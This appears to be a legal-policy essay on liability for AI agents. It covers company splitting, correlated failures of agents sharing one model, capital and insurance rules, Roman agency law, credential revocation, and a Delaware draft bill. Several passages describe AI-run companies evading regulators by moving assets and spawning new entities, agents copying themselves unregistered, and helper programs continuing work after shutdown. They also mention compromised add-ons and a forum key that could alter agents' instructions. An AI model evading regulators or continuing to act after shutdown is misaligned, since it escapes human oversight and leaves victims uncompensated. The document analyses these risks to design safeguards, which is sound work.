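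Maritime law lets a claimant arrest a sister ship, meaning another ship with the same owner. If a ship sinks after causing $3 million of damage, and its owner has another ship worth $5 million, the victim can arrest the second ship. But shipowners commonly put each ship in a separate company. In *The Evpo Agnic* (1988), the English Court of Appeal held that two companies with the same shareholders were still separate owners, so an owner with one company per ship can usually avoid a sister-ship arrest in England.

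South Africa closed this gap with a 1983 statute that lets claimants arrest an "associated ship" if the same person controls both companies. This is a close precedent for what Zucca recommends. The taxis and ships are good evidence that owners will split a business when it is profitable, and that legislators can respond if they want to. We can't infer from these examples how many owners of AI agents would do the same.

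### A thousand agents with the same defect

Even if nobody splits a business on purpose, a capital requirement can fail because many agents cause damage at once. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1% chance a year of causing a loss of $100, and their owners share a pool of $2,000. On average, ten agents cause losses each year, and the claims total $1,000. If the losses are independent, the pool covers every claim in all but about one year in 670. Pooling is attractive because each owner puts in only $2 to cover a possible loss of $100.

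Now suppose all thousand agents run on the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a defect makes them all fail on the same day. The average loss is still $1,000 a year, but it comes as $100,000 in one year in a hundred and nothing in the others. In that year, the pool pays 2% of the claims. To pay them in full, the owners would need to put in $100 per agent.

Real agents probably fall between these two cases. They have different instructions and tools, and a developer who notices the first few failures may be able to fix the model for everyone. Suppose a shared defect accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the 1% risk. About once in a thousand years, a shared failure would then leave $98,000 unpaid, which averages $98 a year, or almost a tenth of all the expected harm. A regulator could still easily think the pool was sound, because it would pay nearly all the ordinary claims.

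Agents with different owners have already been exposed to the same failure. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes two incidents from early 2026. Researchers found 341 malicious exploits in a marketplace of add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, and these had compromised more than 9,000 installations. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents read each other's posts, exposed a database key that an attacker could have used to change those posts, and so alter the instructions reaching thousands of agents. These incidents support Zucca only indirectly, because the weak points were a marketplace and a website rather than a model, but a defect in a popular model could affect many more agents.

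### Risks that a solvency rule ignores

European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year's losses. A regulator might reasonably apply the same standard to companies that use or develop AI agents. Zucca warns that this standard can give companies almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

Suppose a developer's only serious risk is a shared failure that would do $1 billion of damage.

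| Chance of the failure each year | Average damage per year | Capital required by a 99.5% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $6 million | $1 billion |
| 0.4% | $4 million | $0 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $0 |

At 0.6%, the developer has a very strong reason to make its model safer, because reducing the risk to 0.5% would free $1 billion of capital. Below 0.5%, the rule gives it no further reason to improve. Cutting the risk from 0.4% to 0.1% would prevent an average of $3 million of damage a year, but the required capital would stay at zero. If the developer had $50 million of its own to lose, the improvement would reduce its expected payments by only $150,000 a year. It would not spend $1 million on the work, even though the work would be worth $3 million to society as a whole.

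The rule makes insurer failures rare, as insurance regulators intended, but it was not designed to measure how much harm victims suffer when an insurer does fail. Zucca would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. A regulator could charge the developer a fee based on the average damage the developer would leave unpaid. In this example, the fee would fall from $3.8 million to $950,000 as the risk fell from 0.4% to 0.1%, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving the model.

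### Companies that multiply during a lawsuit

The owner in the delivery example split the business before the accident, but Hoel and Aguirre worry about companies that multiply after someone tries to hold them to account. They call a company run by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. In their scenario, as Markovic describes it, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files many court challenges at once, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold the assets.

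People can already do all of this with ordinary companies, though software could do it faster and more cheaply. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to escape creditors, much as a Roman judge added back what a master had taken from the peculium in bad faith. But if $50,000 passes through thirty companies in an afternoon, tracing it could easily cost more than the amount recovered.

Alexander and Simon argue that a state's power to dissolve a company already works as an off-switch. Dissolution is a good answer for a single company, but it helps less if the group can replace that company the same day, and it doesn't compensate the company's victims. A court also may not know how many agents to look for. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an agent can now create lasting copies of itself without anyone registering them or recording what authority each one acts under.

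The scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes the group can keep using banks. Hoel and Aguirre suggest international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from the banking system, which would probably do more than dissolving them one at a time. They admit they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

### Adding the companies together

To deal with splitting, Zucca proposes adding up liability across all companies under common control. The delivery agent's victim could then collect the full $800,000 from the owner's twenty companies, so the owner would gain nothing by dividing the business.

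A law like this has to define control. A majority ownership test is simple, but an owner could evade it by asking friends to hold the shares. A test based on shared software would be too broad, because 10,000 unrelated shops might rent the same agent. A better test would be based on who receives the profits and who can change the agents' instructions. The public register of owners that Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps would make common ownership easier to detect.

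Pooling the companies' assets could hurt a supplier who had checked one company's accounts and relied on its $50,000, because an accident at another company might use up that money. The law could avoid most of this harm by letting injured strangers collect from the whole group only after each company had paid its own suppliers. Strangers would recover somewhat less, but still far more than from a single company.

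Argentina may take a simpler approach. Its bill for "non-human corporations" requires a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). A promoter who owes every company's debts in full has no reason to spread those debts across several companies. But a promoter with no savings gives creditors nothing beyond the $50,000 in the company. Hoel and Aguirre also want an identifiable human behind every company, but they concede that they don't know how to stop people from accepting payment to fill that role.

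### The developer's share of a shared failure

Combining companies under common control does not help when a defect affects a thousand unrelated owners. Only the developer could have prevented the defect, and Zucca argues that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

He compares this to securitization, in which a bank bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The bank might then stop caring whether the borrowers can repay, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. The AI developer is like the bank and the accident victims are like the investors, except that the victims never had a chance to set a price for the risk.

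Zucca concludes that 5% of the unpaid damage would be far too little for a developer to owe. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a defect will make the agents of 1,000 companies do $100,000 of damage per company, or $100 million in total. Each company has $10,000, so they pay $10 million and leave $90 million unpaid. A developer that owed 5% of the unpaid amount would face a bill of $4.5 million, or $45,000 a year on average, so it would not spend $500,000 a year to prevent the defect. If it owed the whole $90 million, prevention would be worth the expense because it would save the developer $900,000 a year on average.

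If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, Zucca would make the developer bear the full $100 million. A likely reason is that companies will pay more for a safer model, to protect the $10,000 each has at stake, only if they can tell it is safer. If they can't, their combined $10 million gives the developer no reason to be careful.

Some proposals would do nearly the opposite. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes one that would make advanced AI a legal person with limited liability and compulsory insurance, and would hold its human creators liable only for egregious conduct. If Zucca is right, this would protect the people best able to prevent a shared failure. California has moved slightly toward Zucca's position. Markovic reports that since January 1, 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.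 But the law does not require developers to hold capital.

Requiring developers to hold large reserves could be expensive. If keeping $100 million in reserve costs 5% a year, a developer pays $5 million a year to cover damage that averages $1 million. A large developer may not need a special reserve, since it could pay from its other assets. A small one might have to stop offering its model to businesses that could do serious damage. That may be the right result for a delivery robot, but it seems excessive for an agent that compares prices. The requirement is even harder to apply to developers who give their models away. They may have little money and no idea who is using the model, so the companies that use it would have to provide the security themselves.

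### What insurers cover and exclude

Compulsory insurance works very well even when an owner splits its agents among many companies. If the law required $1 million of cover for each accident, the victim of a delivery agent would recover the full $800,000. The premium would be at least $8,000 a year per agent. If the insurer could verify that the owner had done the safety check that halves the risk, it could charge $4,000 less, so the owner would be willing to pay $2,000 for the check. The required cover must be large enough, however. Carlton's taxis had compulsory insurance, but it was too small to cover the victim's claim.

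American businesses can't assume that they already have suitable insurance. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, says that if an agent leaks its login details while using another company's service, for example, the claim would fall under cyber insurance. If it sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, the claim would fall under errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Li thinks it is fairly clear that owners are responsible for what their agents do, but unclear how insurers should price the risk. An agent may act differently when given the same task twice, and its records may not be good enough to show why it did what it did.

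Some insurers do not want to cover this risk. One of the optional exclusions that Verisk introduced in January 2026 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims that arise from any use of AI, for its policies on company directors and professional mistakes. Even without an exclusion, standard general liability policies in the United States do not count electronic data as tangible property, so they probably would not pay for a damaged website. A cyber policy might pay, depending on its wording.

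Specialist policies exist, but they can be narrow. In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but a single bad answer from a chatbot otherwise working normally might not qualify. This gap matters to victims because an agent that works 99 times out of 100 can still do $800,000 of damage the one time it fails.

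Insurance is least reliable against shared failures. If an insurer covers a thousand agents that run on one model, and each does $800,000 of damage, the claims come to $800 million. If the insurer caps its total payment for any single defect at $50 million, each victim receives $50,000. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers can reduce the danger by covering agents built on different models, but only a few developers supply the leading ones. Compulsory insurance for users therefore works best alongside liability for developers, and neither should replace the other.

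### The shop with four companies

Suppose the shop runs four copies of its buying agent, each in a separate company with $2,500. One copy orders the $25,000 of goods, which a fire then destroys, and another does the $40,000 of damage to the stranger's website. If the companies' limited liability holds, the supplier gets $2,500, the stranger gets $2,500, or 6.25% of the loss, and the shop keeps the $5,000 in the other two companies.

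If the law pooled the four companies' money and the two creditors shared it in proportion to their claims, the supplier would get about $3,850 and the stranger about $6,150, the same as if the shop had never split its $10,000. To recover the whole $40,000, the stranger needs a source of money outside the four companies, such as an insurance policy that covers damage to websites. If a defect in the model made the agents of 10,000 shops do the same damage on the same day, the claims would reach $400 million, and most of that would probably have to come from the developer.

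## How an agent's authority is withdrawn and who must be told

When thousands of agents share a defective model, their users will want to stop them immediately. Besides switching off the software, a user may have to end the agent's authority as far as the people who deal with it are concerned, and take back the money it holds.

Shutting down an agent, telling suppliers to refuse its orders and emptying its account can each happen without the others. If a shop shuts down its buying agent at noon, a supplier that received an order at 11:59 can still fill it, and the agent's $10,000 stays in its account. If the shop only tells its suppliers to refuse the agent's orders, the agent keeps running and can still flood a stranger's website with requests. If the shop only empties the account, the agent can keep ordering on credit.

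### Withdrawing a fund or a manager in Rome

A Roman master could take back a slave's peculium whenever he liked. To create the fund he had to hand over property, but to end it he only had to show that he no longer wanted the slave to have it. The texts that Scott translates limit the harm to creditors by having the judge add back what the master had removed in bad faith, including a fund he had moved to someone else because he expected a lawsuit. If a fund of 10,000 sesterces fell to 2,000 that way, a creditor with a claim for 9,000 could still recover all of it, assuming the slave owed the master nothing. If the master had withdrawn the money honestly, the creditor could collect only from what was left, plus any benefit the master had received from the contract.

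Creditors could sue over the fund at any time while the slave remained in the master's power. Once the slave died, or the master sold or freed him, they had one year to sue. The year began when a creditor could first sue, so a claim that depended on a future event did not expire before it happened. After a sale, a creditor could also sue the buyer, and then pursue the seller for whatever the buyer did not pay.

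Dismissing a shop manager had to be more public, because the master owed the manager's debts in full. The master could post a notice forbidding contracts with the manager. According to Scott's translation, a customer who could not read, or had not looked, had no excuse if the notice was conspicuous. But if rain destroyed the notice or someone took it away, the master was liable again, even if the manager had removed it to deceive a customer, unless the customer took part in the fraud. The master could limit the ban to certain people, but if he kept changing whom it covered, he was liable to all of them. Even with a valid notice in place, he was still liable up to the value of the peculium.

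When a master died, his heir was liable for contracts the manager made before the heir accepted the estate, even if the heir knew nothing about them. The jurist Pomponius thought that customers did nothing wrong by dealing with the manager when they knew the master was dead. Petrucci's *Protección de quienes contratan con empresas comerciales en la experiencia jurídica romana* discusses the master's death in terms of the customers' reliance on the business.

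### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority can also end without a message. If a shop burns down, for example, a human agent buying desks for it should realize that the owner no longer wants them. An AI agent may not find out about the fire. The desk supplier may not either, and could then still rely on the agent's apparent authority.

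The *Restatement* is less generous to customers than Roman law when a principal dies. The agent's actual authority ends when the agent has notice of the death, and a supplier who also has notice can no longer rely on that authority. If nobody tells the agent or the supplier, the user's estate may have to pay for weeks of groceries ordered after the death.

*Termination Of Agent's Authority*, a section of an older treatise on contracts, says that a principal who withdraws an agent's authority must notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and anyone else whom the earlier agency is likely to mislead. Authority to do a single act ends without notice once the agent has done it, so a user who lets an agent buy one pair of sneakers has little to withdraw afterwards. A shop whose agent has bought from 12 suppliers and asked another 3,000 for prices has many more parties to notify.

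*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law puts this burden on the principal because nobody would trust agents whose principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. If the software is a tool, as DeMott argues, it has no legal authority to lose, but the supplier's reasonable understanding of the order still matters. South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, expect digital credentials to reduce the need for apparent authority, because a supplier could check whether the agent has permission. But the check relies on information that may be several minutes old.

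### Canceling a digital credential

An issuer can make merchants stop accepting a credential in three common ways. It can set the credential to expire soon after it is issued, publish a list of canceled credentials for merchants to download periodically, or run an online service that merchants use to check a credential before they accept an order.

All three can leave a delay, and the number of orders an agent can place during it is the agent's order rate multiplied by the length of the delay. *VERA* (2026), which is about revoking single links in a chain of delegation, counts both the credential's lifetime and the time that news of a cancellation takes to spread. At one order a second, a five-minute credential allows up to 300 orders after cancellation. If the news takes another 20 seconds to arrive, the maximum is 320.

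*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulates an agent that makes 100 requests a second. After the user withdrew its permission, the agent made 6,000 more requests if its credential lasted 60 seconds, and 2,400 if the system checked the credential during use. Sending a cancellation immediately still allowed 500, because the message took five seconds to arrive. If the agent had to renew its credential after every 50 requests, it made only 50. These results follow almost entirely from the assumptions, so the simulation adds little to the arithmetic. But the arithmetic is a good reason to limit the number of requests, because a faster agent reaches the limit sooner but cannot exceed it.

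*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, also recommends such limits and suggests combining them with a standard for sending security alerts between companies in nearly real time. A limit on requests should be paired with a dollar limit, since 50 orders could be worth $500 or $5 million. The request limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten copies of an agent, each with its own credential, could place 500 orders in total.

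### Three hundred orders in five minutes

Suppose the shop's agent runs on another company's servers and begins placing a $100 order every second with the same merchant, on credit. The shop has no access to the software, so it cancels the agent's credential at noon. The merchant checked the credential just before noon and will not check again until 12:05. By then the agent has placed 300 more orders, worth $30,000.

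| Rule | Shop must pay | Merchant cannot collect |
|---|---|---|
| Orders bind the shop until the merchant's next check | $30,000 | $0 |
| A cancellation binds merchants as soon as the shop posts it | $0 | $30,000 |
| A cancellation binds merchants one minute after the shop posts it | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| The shop owes up to a $10,000 fund, whatever notice it gave | $10,000 | $20,000 |

American courts would probably reach the first result if five minutes is a reasonable interval in that trade. The merchant had seen a valid credential from the shop and had heard nothing since. A court might disagree if the merchant could have checked every order for almost nothing, or if the shop had never before placed more than five orders in a day.

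The second rule resembles the Roman rule on shop notices. The Roman rule was fairer because the customer was standing in front of the notice, while a merchant that deals with 10,000 agents has to look up each one. The fourth rule follows the *actio de peculio*, which a notice did not bar.

The one-minute rule, under which a cancellation takes effect after one minute, seems best for automated trade. If every order bound the shop until the merchant's next check, the merchant would gain by checking rarely. If a cancellation took effect at once, the shop would have no reason to warn the merchant directly. The one-minute delay gives the shop a reason to cancel promptly and the merchant a reason to check every minute.

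The amount really at stake depends on what the merchant sells. If it ships goods once a day, it can cancel all 300 orders at 12:05 and lose little. If it sells data or computing time, the agent may already have used what it ordered.

### Helpers and unfinished work

Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents. Under the *Restatement*, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software cannot bear that responsibility, so the principal needs a way to stop the subagents directly.

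Some credentials let an agent make a more limited copy for a helper without contacting the issuer. This is quick, but the issuer may not know which helpers exist. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because canceling the first agent's access does not reliably cancel the copies.

One solution is to make the helpers' authority depend on the agent that appointed them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a helper's credential lapses unless the agent above it keeps proving that it is still running. If the proof is due every 10 seconds, a helper that places one order a second can place about 10 more after the main agent stops. The main agent's secret key must stay secure, because a stray copy of the agent with that key could presumably keep all the helpers working.

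Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example of how a user can wrongly conclude that all work on a task has stopped. An agent makes a reservation with a provider and leaves a message for a second program to complete the transaction. The user then receives confirmation that the task is canceled, revokes the agent's credential and sees that the agent's program has closed. But the second program can still read the message and complete the transaction.

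Zhu and Wang's remedy is to have the provider refuse any action that relies on the withdrawn authority. In their tests, canceling a task did not stop an action that the agent had already scheduled, but withdrawing the agent's authority and adding a block at the provider did. They designed these small tests themselves, so the results are better evidence that the method can work than that real providers would adopt it. If a provider does not answer, the system tells the user that the outcome is unknown rather than reporting success.

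An agent may have more than one user. If a shop and a café share an agent that schedules deliveries, shutting it down when the shop withdraws its authority would disrupt the café's business. Zhu and Wang would let the agent keep working, but only on authority that comes entirely from the café.

Stopping every agent does not cancel the contracts they have made. If the shop's agent agreed in June to buy 50 boxes of paper a month until December, turning it off in August does not release the shop from the later deliveries. If the agent was selling goods, turning it off could itself cause a breach, because customers who have paid are waiting for their orders. Someone has to know what the agent promised, so records of its contracts must remain available after it is turned off.

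### Ending a company in Delaware

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill requires applicants to plan for the end of an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) before the company starts trading. The applicant must swear that it can shut down its agent. It must also explain how it will wind down the test if the test runs its full course, the applicant leaves early or officials suspend it. The plan for a suspension must include emergency measures to stop unauthorized activity.

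The Secretary of State could immediately suspend an owner's participation and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the owner was breaking the law or going beyond the approved purpose. The owner could appeal to the committee that oversees the trial, but no further. Creditors could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, for example because it had too little capital, but they could not suspend it.

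After dissolution, the AIC would continue to exist while it collected its assets and paid its debts, and it could keep trading for a reasonable time if that made the assets worth more. An owner whose test involved continuing duties would have to keep performing them after the test period, or find someone else to do so.

The draft puts the owner in charge of winding up, but it does not specify whether the AI agent then stops being the manager. Under the *Restatement*, an agent's actual authority ends when the company it acts for begins the process of ending its existence, unless another law provides otherwise. A supplier that sold to the agent during the winding up might therefore have to rely on apparent authority.

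Notice is the weakest part of the draft. Before trading, an AIC must warn counterparties that the test may stop early. If the owner does leave early, it must immediately tell the Secretary of State, but the draft doesn't require it to tell counterparties. Counterparties are supposed to know what is in the AIC's public filings, yet the draft requires no filing when an AIC dissolves. The owner files a certificate of cancellation only after the winding up is finished. A supplier that regularly checks the register could therefore trade with a dissolved AIC for months without learning of the dissolution. The committee should require AICs to disclose their dissolution promptly.

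Some creditors could have less time to claim than in Rome. An AIC could write to the creditors it knew about and set a deadline as short as 120 days. A creditor whose claim it rejected would have 90 days to sue. Other creditors would have up to three years after a published notice. But the owner would have to keep its records for only two years after leaving the trial, so the evidence could disappear before the last claims expired.

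The draft treats withdrawals of money somewhat as the praetor did. An owner who took money out before dissolution and left the AIC short of capital would have to return the excess only if the owner knew that the payment broke the rules.

### What a rule of notice would need

A workable rule needs one public register of cancellations that merchants' computers can read, and a fixed time after which a cancellation binds everyone. A minute might suit merchants that trade automatically, while a plumber who takes orders by email might need a day. The principal should also directly notify anyone with an open order or a regular account. This should be easy, because software can record everyone the agent has dealt with.

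The rule must also settle who bears the loss when the register fails. Roman law held the master liable if rain washed away his notice, but he could check his own shopfront, whereas a shop cannot repair a public register. A merchant that gets no answer from the register should usually hold the order until it works again, except perhaps for payments of a few cents.

A cancellation should also cover the agent's helpers but leave existing contracts in force. If the law caps the principal's liability at a fund, the money has to stay there for a time after cancellation. Otherwise the principal could cancel the credential and empty the account at the same time. Roman law's one-year period would be simple, but it would hold money long after most small purchases were complete. A register like Katz's, which lists open claims and when they expire, could release the money gradually.

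Notice that an agent's authority has been withdrawn does not help strangers the agent is harming. If an agent is flooding a website with requests, the website's owner needs someone to switch the agent off, whether or not suppliers still accept its orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a responsible company director could not deploy an agent without a way to revoke its authority, given the harm it could do at scale. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a way of stopping the software. A shop that cancels its agent's credential but leaves the agent running may still have to pay for the harm to the website.
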